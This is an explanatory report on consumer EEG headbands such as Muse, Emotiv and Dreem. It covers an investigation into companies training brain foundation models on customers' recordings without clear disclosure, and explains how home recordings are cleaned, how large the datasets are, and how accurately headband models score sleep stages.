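# AI models trained on brainwave recordings from consumer headbands

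## Brainwave headbands and what the November 2026 investigation found

A brainwave headband is a consumer device that records the brain's electrical activity through a few electrodes on the skin of the head. People buy one to track their sleep, get feedback while they meditate, or see a score for how well they are concentrating. The headband sends its signal to a phone app, which usually passes it on to the maker's servers for analysis, so a company with many customers can build up a very large archive of recordings. In November 2026 the magazine *Science* reported that several companies had been training AI models on their archives without, at first, disclosing it in their privacy policies.

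In the 2010s, a small number of research-focused companies began adapting medical equipment for neuroscience studies outside the clinic, according to the *neurotech market atlas* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Portable and fairly cheap consumer wearables followed, with phone apps and cloud software to analyse their recordings. Muse, the headband at the centre of the *Science* story, is made by Interaxon, which Ariel Garten, Trevor Coleman and Chris Aimone founded in Toronto in 2007. It went on sale in May 2014, according to the encyclopedia entry *Muse (headband)*. Emotiv, a San Francisco company, dates its work on wearable systems to 2011. Neurable, in Boston, builds its sensors into headphones. Larger firms have shown interest too. In 2023, Apple patented a design for sensors in its AirPods earphones, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding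 Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*

### What EEG measures

All these devices use electroencephalography, or EEG. Neurons in the brain's outer layer, the cortex, signal to one another with small electrical currents. The current from one neuron is too weak to detect from outside the head. When many thousands of neighbouring neurons are active in sync, their currents add up, and a little of the total reaches the scalp. An electrode there picks it up as a voltage, measured against a second, reference electrode. The signal from one electrode is called a channel. The voltages are usually tens of millionths of a volt, and a blink or a clenched jaw easily produces a signal large enough to hide them.

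The German psychiatrist Hans Berger made the first human EEG recordings in 1924 and saw that the trace was rhythmic. Researchers still describe EEG by its rhythms, which they sort into frequency bands, measured in hertz (cycles per second).

| Band | Approximate range | Where it is typically strong |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | Drowsiness and light sleep |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | Relaxed wakefulness with the eyes closed |
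| Beta | 13–30 Hz | Alert wakefulness |
| Gamma | Above 30 Hz | Some kinds of perception and attention; hard to separate from muscle activity at the scalp |

The limits are conventions, and textbooks differ by a hertz or so. The right-hand column is also less exact than it looks. Theta rises when a person is nodding off, but over the front of the head it can also rise when someone holds a list of numbers in mind. A reading of "calm" or "focus" is therefore an inference about a person's state, based on evidence from the bands.

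EEG tracks changes in the brain within thousandths of a second, much faster than a brain scanner can. It is poor at showing where those changes happen, because the skull blurs the signal, and it barely picks up activity deep in the brain. So EEG works best for conditions that involve large areas of cortex at once. Sleep is the clearest example, and many epileptic seizures are another. *Next Wild West*, a Law in Action blog post on the trade in mental data, lists alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety levels among the overall states that EEG can reveal. Companies already sell real-time scores for some of these.

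Neurable tells its customers that EEG cannot "read your mind" or expose private thoughts. The company has an obvious interest in reassuring them, but the physics broadly supports the claim. An EEG voltage sums the activity of a huge number of cells, so it keeps very little of what any small group of them was doing. A recording might still reveal plenty that the wearer didn't intend to share, such as signs of age or of a neurological illness.

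### Four electrodes and a full cap

In a hospital, a technician measures the patient's head and attaches around twenty electrodes at standard positions from the forehead to the back of the skull, using paste or gel to improve the contact. The technician can also press down an electrode that comes loose. With electrodes across the whole head, a neurologist can compare regions and see, for instance, that an abnormal discharge starts over the left temple. Research caps often carry 64 electrodes or more.

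The Muse headband has four EEG sensors, two on the forehead and two behind the ears. They are dry, so the wearer can put the band on alone in a few seconds. The band has no sensors on the top or back of the head. Alpha waves are strongest at the back, so the band records them from a distance, while the forehead sensors, right above the eyes, pick up every blink. If the band slips during the night, nobody is there to straighten it.

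A routine hospital recording lasts less than an hour, and a patient may have one or two in a lifetime, while a customer who likes a sleep headband may wear it for hundreds of nights. CFG's *promise and peril* argues that although such devices do not yet match medical equipment in signal quality, they are valuable because they record continuously and in ordinary life. Laboratory studies, in which people sit still and respond to simulated surroundings, have long struggled to do that. Much of the value of the companies' archives depends on whether many hours of mediocre recordings can substitute for fewer hours of good ones, which is an empirical question. Law in Action reports that Ramses Alcaide, who has a commercial interest in the field as Neurable's chief executive, believes AI has helped turn noisy signals from imperfect recording systems into reliable data.

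### Training a model on brainwaves

An AI model of this kind is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of EEG and outputs something such as a sleep stage. Developers train it by running examples through the formula and adjusting the numbers slightly each time, so that the output moves closer to the right answer. That answer often comes from a person, such as a sleep technician who has marked each half-minute of a night as light sleep, deep sleep or dreaming. Developers call such an answer a label. Labels are slow and expensive to produce, and recordings made at home normally come without any. To get around this shortage, developers build foundation models. They first train the model on a large set of mostly unlabelled recordings, using exercises whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in a few seconds that the developers have hidden. After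 this stage, called pretraining, they adapt the model to particular tasks with far fewer labelled examples.

Large language models are first trained in much the same way, on text instead of voltages. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe brain foundation models as general-purpose systems that learn from large collections of EEG, brain scans and other neural data and adapt readily to later tasks. They note that such data historically came from clinics and research projects, under tight rules. Headband recordings come from consumer products sold through shops and app stores. David Lyreskog, an Oxford ethicist interviewed by Scientific American, calls the regulation of consumer devices "a wild west".

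### The investigation and its main findings

*Science* carried out its investigation with the AI Accountability Network of the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism. The investigation took a year, according to Bradbury's (2026) article for the security company Malwarebytes, *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*. Other outlets reported the story within days. Their reports all rely on the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm its findings, but they differ in some useful details.

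*Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* (Tom's Hardware, 9 November) reports the central finding that several consumer neurotechnology companies are using their customers' EEG recordings to develop brain foundation models, and that they initially failed to spell out this use in their privacy policies. Companies in the sector have accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG, according to the same article. 許 (2026) makes a stronger claim in *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI*, writing that most of the companies had not clearly told users about it. (The headline says that agreeing to see a sleep report is not the same as authorising the use of one's brainwaves.) "Several" is the safer reading, since 許 names only two companies, Interaxon and Emotiv.

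The companies hold tens of millions of hours of recordings, but no one is known to have trained a model on that much. Some headlines confuse the amount held with the amount used for training. The only training figure that press accounts attribute to a named headband maker is far smaller.

### Interaxon

Interaxon used about 50,000 hours of EEG from Muse users to train a brain foundation model. According to 許, the company itself acknowledged this figure, which makes it more reliable than an outside estimate.

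If all 50,000 hours in Interaxon's training set were recorded during sleep, at eight hours a night, they would amount to 6,250 nights, or about what seventeen people would record by wearing the band every night for a year. The recordings may come from many more people and include short meditation sessions. With four sensors, 50,000 hours would give up to 200,000 channel-hours (one channel-hour is one hour of signal from one channel). Even if the industry's total of "tens of millions" of hours means only twenty million, Interaxon's training set is a quarter of one percent of it.

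Interaxon removed names and email addresses from the recordings before training. Its privacy policy at the time did not mention that users' recordings might train AI. When *Science* raised this with the company, its chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, replied, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." Interaxon then changed the policy, though reports differ slightly on the new wording. Bradbury reports that it says de-identified data is used to train machine-learning models. *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that it says such data could be used, which would reserve permission without stating that the company does this.

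Either way, Kumentas conceded a point about notifying customers that their recordings will train a model, which is different from asking them first. Interaxon does not promise to ask in any of these accounts. Tech Times UK points out that the change also came late for the people whose recordings were already in the training set.

It is much less clear what the Interaxon model can do. Bradbury and Tech Times UK both mention seizures as the sort of pattern that models trained on EEG can learn to recognise, but Tech Times UK adds that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model detects them. 許 describes a seizure detector from another company, Piramidal, a start-up working with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. Piramidal used more than four million hours of EEG to develop the detector, which caught 90% of seizures in early research. It would be a mistake to apply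 that result to Muse, because Piramidal used eighty times as much EEG as Interaxon and 許 does not connect those recordings with headbands. The 90% is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that sounded continuously would catch every seizure.

### Emotiv

The evidence about Emotiv is thinner, because 許's article is a reprint from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, which was summarising *Science*, and it gives neither the number of hours recorded nor the names of the devices. 許 reports that Emotiv trained what it calls a "Large Brain Model" on recordings from users of its higher-end devices. 許 also reports that, under pressure from the investigation, Emotiv changed its privacy terms to require users to opt in before it trains models on their de-identified neural data, which, if true, goes further than Interaxon did.

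Emotiv's own documents support part of this. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective 3 July 2025, the company does not treat EEG as personal information, reasoning that a recording by itself "does not and cannot identify you". Its definition of EEG data also includes the results of analysis, such as performance scores and facial expressions inferred from the signal. Customers who accept the licence agreement allow Emotiv to use non-identifiable EEG from any Emotiv-enabled application to provide and improve its services, and for scientific and historical research. Some applications let customers opt out of sharing, but those who do so get a restricted service.

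Those clauses do not mention training an AI model. A company lawyer could probably argue that training falls under improving the services or research, but a customer reading the same words could easily fail to think of it. The 2025 policy is therefore consistent with 許's description of the earlier situation, with broad permission by default and no explicit mention of AI. It does not show that the Large Brain Model was trained on customers' recordings.

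Emotiv set stricter rules for others than for itself. Under the same policy, outside developers whose applications collect EEG must ask for users' explicit consent, and researchers must ask for participants' explicit consent for each experiment. For its own use of recordings from its applications, Emotiv relied on the licence agreement. This is somewhat at odds with Emotiv's *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, where the company writes that it gathers, stores and analyses raw EEG with users' "explicit consent". Many people would hesitate to call a click on a licence agreement explicit consent.

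The reported move to opt-in is harder to check. The 2025 policy predates the investigation's publication by sixteen months. Emotiv's *Cookie Policy* (2026), in force since 6 August, defers to the company's main privacy policy and a separate Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy on neural data. It commits Emotiv to keeping EEG data separate from advertising cookies but does not mention AI training. Neither document confirms the change, so for now 许 is the only source for it.

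There is less reason to doubt that Emotiv wants to build AI on brain data, since it describes its mission as making such data more useful "as the foundation for cognitive AI infrastructure". Neurable compares itself with OpenAI, which it says trained its models on internet data, and says it trains its own on "ethically-sourced, consented, de-identified neurodata". These are the companies' descriptions of themselves, but they suggest that the practice was no secret in the industry. *Science* found, however, that the documents customers agree to did not clearly disclose it.

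### What remains unknown

The press accounts do not break down the tens of millions of hours by company, so the total could be spread over dozens of firms or belong mostly to two or three. The investigators did examine the policies of 57 companies that collect brain data. It is also unclear how many people the recordings come from. A million hours from a thousand frequent users would be a very different resource from a million hours from half a million people who each tried the headband for two hours.

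The quality of the recorded hours is just as unclear. A night when one sensor lost contact at midnight counts the same as a clean one unless someone has removed it, and the reports do not show whether the totals were calculated before or after such cleaning. They also do not give separate totals for sleep, which is comparatively easy to interpret, and for meditation or desk work.

The biggest gap in the press accounts is what Interaxon, Emotiv and the other companies building brain foundation models intend to use them for, and how well any of the models works. The term "brain foundation model" describes how developers build a system but doesn't specify its purpose. The same pretrained model could score sleep more accurately in the app the customer already uses, estimate the risk of a disease, or go unused after an experiment.

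## How home recordings become training data

Before a headband recording can be used to train a model, software has to deal with gaps in the signal, filter out electrical interference, discard stretches ruined by movement and cut the rest into short pieces of equal length. *Do try this at home* (Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of this process for Muse recordings. The study used recordings from Interaxon's archive to predict people's ages from their EEG, and the company's co-founder Chris Aimone was a co-author. Interaxon may have prepared the 50,000 hours of recordings used to train its foundation model differently, but it would have faced the same problems.

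### From the forehead to the server

The study used the Muse S, a version of the headband that people can wear in bed. It has two electrodes on the forehead, at positions neurologists call Fp1 and Fp2, and two behind the ears, at TP9 and TP10. The headband measures all four 256 times a second against a reference contact in the middle of the forehead (Fpz). A night of 7.6 hours, the average in the study's main sleep sample, produces about 7 million numbers per electrode, or 28 million in all.

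Each of the four channels records the voltage difference between one electrode and a shared reference at Fpz. If the Fpz contact comes loose, all four channels go bad at once, whereas a loose electrode behind the left ear affects only its own channel.

The headband sends its readings to the phone over Bluetooth in small bundles called packets. When the connection is weak, some packets never arrive. Banville and colleagues filled each gap with a straight line from the last value before it to the first value after it. This does little harm when the gap lasts a few hundredths of a second, but a line lasting several seconds contains no brain activity and still counts towards the length of the recording.

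Recordings go from the phone to Interaxon's database. According to an older ScienceBlog article, users could choose to share their EEG for research, and the company opened the resulting database to qualified researchers. Interaxon collected the recordings in the age study under a July 2020 privacy policy, which customers accepted in order to use the headband.

### What movement, sweat and poor contact do

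A voltage unrelated to brain activity forms where an electrode touches skin, and it can be far larger than the EEG. The electronics can remove this voltage while it stays constant, but when a sleeper turns over, the electrode slides or presses harder and the voltage jumps. The jump can reach hundreds of microvolts (millionths of a volt), compared with tens for the EEG. Muscles also produce electrical activity. Clenching the jaw produces fast activity that overlaps with the beta and gamma bands, so a model that doesn't account for this could misclassify jaw clenching as alertness.

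Sweat changes the salt and moisture under the electrode, which makes the voltage drift over several seconds. Most of this drift is slower than one cycle per second, so part of it falls in the delta band, where deep sleep shows up. A hot bedroom can therefore add slow waves that the brain didn't produce. But dry electrodes conduct better once the skin beneath them is slightly damp, so the signal from a dry headband often improves in the minutes after the wearer puts it on. Banville and colleagues dropped the first minute of every meditation session because the signal might still have been settling.

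Poor contact raises the electrical resistance between skin and electrode, so the channel picks up more hum from household wiring. If contact fails completely, the channel records a flat line or meaningless noise. Evidence on how well consumer devices work despite these problems in daily life is still limited, according to *Beyond the lab* (2025), a comparison of the Muse S and Emotiv's EPOC X headset with a research-grade system.

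### Cleaning and cutting

Banville and colleagues used only recordings with excellent signal quality. They accepted meditation sessions of at least five minutes and overnight recordings of between five and eleven hours, and they balanced participants' ages as evenly as they could between 18 and 81. Their results therefore apply to good home recordings. The typical recording in the archive is presumably worse, and a company that trained on the whole archive would include some very poor overnight recordings.

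The researchers then filtered the recordings, keeping frequencies between 0.1 and 49 Hz and using narrow "notch" filters to suppress mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in some countries and 60 Hz in others. They also put notches at 16, 21.3, 32 and 42.7 Hz, where the hardware had left spurious peaks in some recordings. Those four frequencies lie in the beta and gamma bands, so the filters also removed a little genuine brain signal. The loss was probably worthwhile, because a model can learn a hardware peak as readily as a brain rhythm and might end up recognising a batch of headbands instead of brain activity.

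The researchers then cut each night into 30-second windows, the standard unit for scoring sleep, and each meditation session into 10-second windows. A night of 7.6 hours gives 912 windows. They threw out any window whose highest and lowest voltages differed by more than 250 microvolts, and reduced the rest to 128 samples a second, still enough to represent everything below 49 Hz. The voltage limit catches someone turning over in bed, but the signal from a mildly tense jaw or a dead electrode can stay well under it.

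*LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a project by researchers at two Shanghai universities and Microsoft Research Asia, used as much public EEG as its researchers could find. Its software cuts recordings around gaps instead of filling them, and drops any channel that never changes or has at least 1% of its values missing. It also filters out frequencies below 0.5 Hz, which removes more sweat drift than a 0.1 Hz limit would, but also removes some of the slowest waves of deep sleep. Although most of the recordings came from hospitals and laboratories, the researchers rejected about 14% of their windows for severe quality problems.

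Recording windows with fewer than eight usable channels stayed in the collection, but the training software sampled them at a quarter of the normal rate. A Muse recording, with four channels, would fall into that group.

The AI company Zyphra found that it could keep much more data by removing noise more selectively. For its first EEG model, it blanked out a channel for an entire recording if any long stretch was noisy. *ZUNA1.1* (Zyphra, 2026) describes the successor, for which the company scored the quality of every channel each second, so a channel with one bad hour in an eight-hour recording could still contribute the other seven. The new method also let Zyphra include datasets that its old software couldn't use, and its collection grew from about 2 million to about 3.5 million channel-hours. The size of an EEG collection thus depends partly on the rules for cleaning it, so a total reported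 without those rules omits important information.

### Why most home recordings have no labels

After cleaning, a developer has thousands of windows but usually doesn't know what was happening in any of them. A technician in a sleep laboratory typically needs an hour or more to label one night, even with sensors that a headband lacks, such as one on the chin that shows when the muscles go slack in REM sleep. At one hour per night, labeling 50,000 hours of recordings, or roughly 6,600 nights, would take one person more than three working years.

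Cost isn't the only obstacle to labelling recordings. Experts can identify sleep stages from a night's recording, but they can't tell from ten seconds of a meditation recording whether the person's mind was wandering. Only the wearer could say, and asking would interrupt the meditation. Medical labels are missing because Interaxon's customers don't hand over their health records when they buy a headband. Banville and colleagues had so little background information that they couldn't tell whether people in their sample had a medical condition. They took ages from user profiles and accepted that some customers might not have entered their real age.

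One way around the shortage is to have a model do the labelling. For the age study, the researchers used a sleep-staging model, trained on a smaller, labelled set of Muse S nights, to assign sleep stages to the rest. This takes little time or money, but the labels are predictions, and any systematic mistake the model makes carries over into later work that uses them. Another approach is to do as much of the training as possible without labels. *Neural Representation Learning in the Wild*, by Interaxon researchers Abou Jaoude, Aimone and colleagues, describes using self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the recordings themselves, to build models that can cope with "sparsely labeled brain activity". The paper also mentions a platform on which outside researchers can run studies with Muse users and collect questionnaire answers along with the EEG, which would add some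 labels.

### The size of the collections

Interaxon, which calls itself Muse in its announcements, reported in June 2025 that it had recorded over 1 billion minutes (about 16.7 million hours) of brain activity in more than 16 million sessions (Muse, 2025). If the figure is right, Interaxon alone could account for a large part of the tens of millions of hours that Tom's Hardware reported for the whole sector.

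The archive has grown quickly. In October 2021, Muse (2021) reported a total of over 100 million minutes, a tenth of the later figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered meditation and the later one also includes sleep and cognitive exercises. Taken at face value, they imply that Interaxon added an average of about 11,000 hours a day between the two dates.

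The 50,000 hours in the reported training set are about 0.3% of the archive, or less than five days' worth of new recordings at the average rate. At 256 samples a second on each of four channels, they contain about 184 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, they would take up about 370 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable hard drive.

Interaxon has given inconsistent figures for the size of its training set. In March 2025, Muse announced that its foundation model had been trained on over 80,000 sessions. If those sessions are the same recordings as the 50,000 hours reported in the *Science* investigation, they lasted about 38 minutes on average, which is plausible for a mixture of short meditations and full nights. In a later announcement about new sleep features, Muse said the training data was over 1 billion minutes, which is the size of its entire archive and more than 300 times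 the *Science* figure. Interaxon may have trained a new and much larger model, or someone in marketing may have confused the data the company holds with the data it trained on. The 50,000-hour figure is safer because it comes from an outside investigation rather than the company's marketing.

Academic researchers without any customers can now gather more than 50,000 hours of recordings. The *LaBraM at Scale* project collected about 92,000 hours from 514 datasets and kept 79,910 after screening. More than a third of the hours it kept came from a single collection of intensive-care recordings. The researchers did not give the total in channel-hours, but they used 35.2 million windows and adjusted their length so that each held about 256 channel-seconds, for example 16 channels for 16 seconds or 64 channels for four. That comes to roughly 2.5 million channel-hours.

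| Collection | Hours | Channel-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interaxon's archive, June 2025 | Over 16.7 million | Up to about 67 million |
| Interaxon's reported training set | About 50,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| *LaBraM at Scale*, after screening | 79,910 | Roughly 2.5 million (estimate) |
| ZUNA1.1 | – | About 3.5 million |

Interaxon's training set has more than 60% as many hours as the Shanghai collection but only about 8% as many channel-hours. It is about one-seventeenth the size of the collection used to train ZUNA1.1. If Interaxon trained on its full archive, its training set would be nineteen times as large as ZUNA1.1's.

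### Hours, channel-hours, sessions and people

Each of these units can make a collection look big or small. A night on a Muse headband yields about 30 channel-hours, while a volunteer in a 64-channel research cap produces twice as many in a single hour. Channel-hours somewhat overstate the cap's advantage, because the skull blurs the signal and neighbouring electrodes record much the same thing, so 64 channels don't carry sixteen times as much information as four. But the extra electrodes do record information that a headband can't. One of the tasks Zyphra trained its model on was reconstructing a full cap of up to 256 channels from as few as four electrodes. This was much harder than filling short gaps, and the model soon stopped improving at it. Zyphra suspects that the missing information may be unrecoverable.

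Sessions are the least informative unit, since a five-minute meditation and a full night of sleep each count as one. Interaxon's totals give an average of about an hour per session, though perhaps very few sessions lasted close to an hour. In the age study, meditation sessions averaged 14 minutes and nights 7.6 hours. If those averages held across the archive, only about one session in nine would be a night, but those nights would account for 80% of the hours. Interaxon could then accurately describe its archive as mostly meditation or mostly sleep, depending on whether it counted sessions or hours.

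For some purposes, the number of people recorded matters most, but companies seldom report it alongside the hours. Banville and colleagues had one set of 4,191 meditation sessions, each from a different person, totaling about 970 hours. Another of their sets had 539 nights from just four people, or about 4,150 hours. The first set is far better for studying how brains differ with age, even though it has less than a quarter of the hours. The second is much more useful for measuring how much one person's EEG varies from night to night. Researchers have also directly tested whether more hours of either kind make a better foundation model.

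The best available indication of how many people contributed to Interaxon's full archive dates from 2021, when Muse counted more than 500,000 users. If that many people had contributed equally to the 16.7 million hours, each would have supplied about 33 hours, or a little over four nights. Actual use is surely much more uneven, with some customers wearing the band every night and many others stopping after a week.

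### Two claims to the largest dataset

Interaxon and Emotiv both claim the world's largest collection of EEG. In *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Emotiv's chief executive, Le (2025), wrote that users' shared recordings had given the company "the world's largest dataset of EEG data from the brain". Le mentioned hundreds of thousands of users in more than 140 countries but did not say how many hours of recordings the company had. Four months later, Muse announced that it had "the world's largest longitudinal EEG dataset", but the company description at the end of the announcement claimed "one of the largest EEG collections in the world".

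Both claims might be true. "Longitudinal" means that the same people were recorded repeatedly over time, so Interaxon could have the most repeat recordings while Emotiv had the most overall. The ranking could also depend on the unit used. Emotiv's EPOC X has 14 channels, so an hour on it yields three and a half times as many channel-hours as an hour on a Muse. Emotiv would need fewer than 5 million hours from 14-channel headsets to match Interaxon's 67 million channel-hours.

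To settle the question, both companies would have to publish, as of the same date, how many hours of recordings pass the same quality test, how many channels those recordings have, how many people they come from, and how the hours are divided among those people. Emotiv would also have to separate its customers' recordings from outside data, since Le wrote that the company had added Alzheimer's data to its dataset. An independent auditor would need access to both archives to check the figures.

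Piramidal reportedly used more than four million hours of EEG for its seizure detector. If those recordings had the twenty or so channels usual in hospitals, they would total about 80 million channel-hours, more than Interaxon's entire archive.

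## Models that score sleep stages

Scoring sleep is the most established use of headband recordings. A scoring model divides the night into 30-second windows and labels each one as wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM. The app then adds up the labels to show how long the wearer slept and how much of that was deep sleep (N3) or REM. Unlike "focus" or "calm", these labels have a long-standing medical definition, so it is fairly easy to check a headband's labels against those that trained people give the same night.

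### What a technologist looks for

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) defines the sleep stages. Under its rules, a sleep technologist labels each window of the recording by its dominant pattern.

| Stage | Main signs | Average share of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha waves when the eyes are closed; blinks | 18% |
| N1 | Alpha fades into weaker, mixed waves, largely theta; the eyes roll slowly | 7% |
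| N2 | Sleep spindles (bursts at about 11–16 Hz lasting at least half a second) and K-complexes (single large, sharp waves) | 41% |
| N3 | Tall, slow delta waves for at least a fifth of the window | 17% |
| REM | Weak, mixed waves, some shaped like saw teeth; darting eyes; slack muscles | 17% |

The shares come from Markov, Elgendi and Menon (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices*, a meta-analysis of 43 studies.

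Technologists also look at the surrounding windows. They usually score a window without a spindle as N2 if the sleeper was in N2 just before and nothing suggests a change. N1 and REM can look much alike in the EEG, so technologists tell them apart by eye movements, chin muscle activity and the preceding windows. N1 is the hardest stage to label because it has no distinctive feature. It begins when alpha waves fade, and some people produce little alpha even when they are awake.

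### From a window to a stage

Bitbrain, a Spanish company that makes a headband called Ikon Sleep, has described its scoring network in detail in *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (Estevan, Sierra-Torralba and colleagues, 2025). The network takes two forehead channels at 128 samples a second, so each 30-second window contains 7,680 numbers. The first part of the network, the encoder, reduces these to 64 by sliding small filters along the signal, each of which responds to a particular shape. Training is likely to produce a filter that responds to spindles, without anyone programming in their shape, because such a filter helps the network identify N2 correctly.

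The second part of the network takes the summaries of 100 consecutive windows, or fifty minutes of sleep, and processes each one using the summaries around it. It then scores each window for all five sleep stages and labels it with the highest-scoring stage.

The Dreem headband works similarly. The French company Dreem developed it, and Beacon Biosignals of Boston now owns it. According to a summary Beacon filed with the American medical-device regulator (FDA, 2023), the Dreem 3S first converts the signal into frequency spectra, which show how strong each rhythm is. The network scores several windows at a time and moves forward one window every 30 seconds. The software then combines the several predictions for each window. The Dreem 3S also has electrodes at the back of the head, where alpha is strongest, and a motion sensor.

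### Where the labels come from

To train such a network, a company usually has people sleep in a laboratory wearing both the headband and the full set of polysomnography sensors. Technologists label the sleep stages in the polysomnography, and the company copies their labels onto the headband's recording of the same night. The network learns to reproduce the labels from the headband's channels alone. It can then score nights recorded at home without polysomnography.

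Technologists don't normally label the headband's recording directly because they rely on eye and muscle sensors that it lacks, as Estevan and colleagues explain. For Bitbrain's labelled set, 128 healthy adults each spent a night wearing both the headband and standard sleep-lab sensors. Three experts scored each night, at least two had to agree on a label, and a fourth settled any remaining disputes. *Sleep Staging for Wearable Electroencephalography Leveraging Machine Learning and Conventional Polysomnography Datasets* (Yilmaz, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) calls the need to collect a large dataset for every new device one of the field's main bottlenecks.

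Muse's *Revolutionizing sleep monitoring* describes how Interaxon avoided the expense of laboratory nights by having two technologists label 200 Muse S nights from 147 people using the headband's own signal. The company trained its model on 126 of the nights, tuned it on 33 and tested it on the other 41, where it agreed with the technologists on 86% of windows. This test was less informative than a comparison with laboratory recordings, because the technologists and the model used the same four channels and neither could detect anything the headband missed.

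The trained model then scored the 1,020 nights recorded at home in the age study by Banville and colleagues. Interaxon's archive may hold well over a million more nights that the model could score.

### From a confusion matrix to kappa

A confusion matrix shows how often each model label coincided with each expert label. The one below covers 38 people with disturbed sleep who wore a Dreem 3S during polysomnography. Its counts are approximate, calculated by multiplying the percentages in the FDA summary by the number of windows in each stage.

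| Headband's label | Experts: wake | Experts: N1 | Experts: N2 | Experts: N3 | Experts: REM | Headband total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | **6,094** | 364 | 105 | 4 | 80 | 6,647 |
| N1 | 296 | **1,425** | 316 | 0 | 57 | 2,094 |
| N2 | 54 | 563 | **14,676** | 82 | 125 | 15,500 |
| N3 | 13 | 5 | 2,051 | **3,836** | 0 | 5,905 |
| REM | 255 | 225 | 386 | 0 | **5,161** | 6,027 |
| Experts' total | 6,719 | 2,582 | 17,534 | 3,922 | 5,690 | 36,447 |

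Accuracy is the share of windows on the diagonal, where the headband and the experts agree. That is 31,192 out of 36,447, or 85.6%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The experts labelled 48.1% of the windows N2 and the headband labelled 42.5% of them N2. If the headband had handed out its labels at random in those proportions, the two would still have coincided on N2 in 0.481 × 0.425, or 20.5%, of windows. The same sum gives 3.4% for wake, 0.4% for N1, 1.7% for N3 and 2.6% for REM, for a total of 28.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the headband achieved:

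kappa = (85.6 − 28.6) / (100 − 28.6) = 0.80

(The published percentages for REM add up to only 95.3%, which leaves about 270 windows missing from the matrix. Kappa stays close to 0.80 wherever they belong.)

Accuracy for a single stage can be very misleading. The headband missed 1,157 N1 windows and wrongly labelled 669 others as N1. Those 1,826 mistakes in 36,447 windows give it 95% accuracy on N1, even though it found only 55% of the N1 windows. A model that never used the N1 label would be 93% accurate. The kappa for N1 alone is about 0.58.

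The matrix also shows that the Dreem 3S overestimates deep sleep (N3). It found 98% of the windows that the experts labelled N3, but it also labelled 2,051 N2 windows as N3. As a result, it reported 50% more deep sleep than the experts did, or about 26 extra minutes per person.

### Results for Muse, Dreem and a rival

The table gives kappa against polysomnography, overall and for each stage. The values for the Dreem 3S come from the matrix above.

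| Device and study | People | Who scored the polysomnography | Overall | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse S, 2025 | 47 | One technologist | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Dreem, 2020 | 25 | Five experts | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Dreem 3S, 2023 | 38 | Expert consensus | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Dreem, 2025, older adults | 62 | Two experts | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
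| WPSG-I, 2025 | 20 | Two experts | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Average for five-stage studies of wearables | – | Varies | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The Muse S result comes from *Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor* (Lanthier, Foti and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers in Ottawa and Montreal. Fifty-six adults wore the headband while sleeping in a laboratory, but nine recordings were unusable because of poor signal quality. According to the journal version, Lanthier (2026), a research award funded the work and Interaxon supplied headbands but no money. Interaxon's software scored the headband recordings, and the company did not see the polysomnography.

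The Muse S identified REM sleep very well, probably because its forehead electrodes also pick up eye movements. Like the Dreem 3S, it overestimated deep sleep. Its average overestimate was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 60 minutes the technologist found. It overestimated total sleep time by only about 7 minutes.

The test conditions favored the headband, because the participants averaged 32 years of age and technicians put it on for them. Participants put on the device themselves at home in only one of the 43 wearable studies that Markov and colleagues reviewed. Lanthier and colleagues also noticed that the headband's signal quality could fall after 14 to 20 nights of use, which matters for a product meant to be worn every night.

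The early evidence for Dreem comes from its makers. *The Dreem Headband compared to polysomnography for electroencephalographic signal acquisition* (2020) reports an average accuracy of 83.5% in 25 people. *Morning Appointment Time Rather Than Training Load Affects Sleep*, a study of rugby players who wore the headband, attributes that validation to the manufacturer's scientific team. Beacon submitted the 2023 results to get the Dreem 3S cleared for sale. In December 2024 it got permission to keep updating the scoring algorithm under a plan agreed in advance, according to AASM's *FDA authorizes Dreem 3S algorithm updates*. The current version may therefore perform differently.

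Beacon's latest study, *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* (Frati Savietto, Guillot and colleagues, 2026), tested the headband, now called Waveband, on people with insomnia symptoms. Six technologists scored the polysomnography. Eight of the eleven authors work for Beacon or Dreem. Thirty-eight people completed the study, the same number as in the FDA filing, so it may well be the same trial and should probably not count as separate evidence.

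The results for older adults are much worse. In the study of 62 people with an average age of about 70, twelve of whom had Alzheimer's disease, Dreem's software agreed with the experts on only 69% of windows and detected very little N1. Sleep changes with age and illness, and *Convenient characterization of sleep EEG in persons at risk* (Qin and Chee, 2025) notes that people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's may have broken sleep and less slow-wave sleep. These patterns would be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on younger, healthier people. This is a problem for companies that hope to detect cognitive decline from sleep, since their models may be least reliable for older people and those with cognitive impairment.

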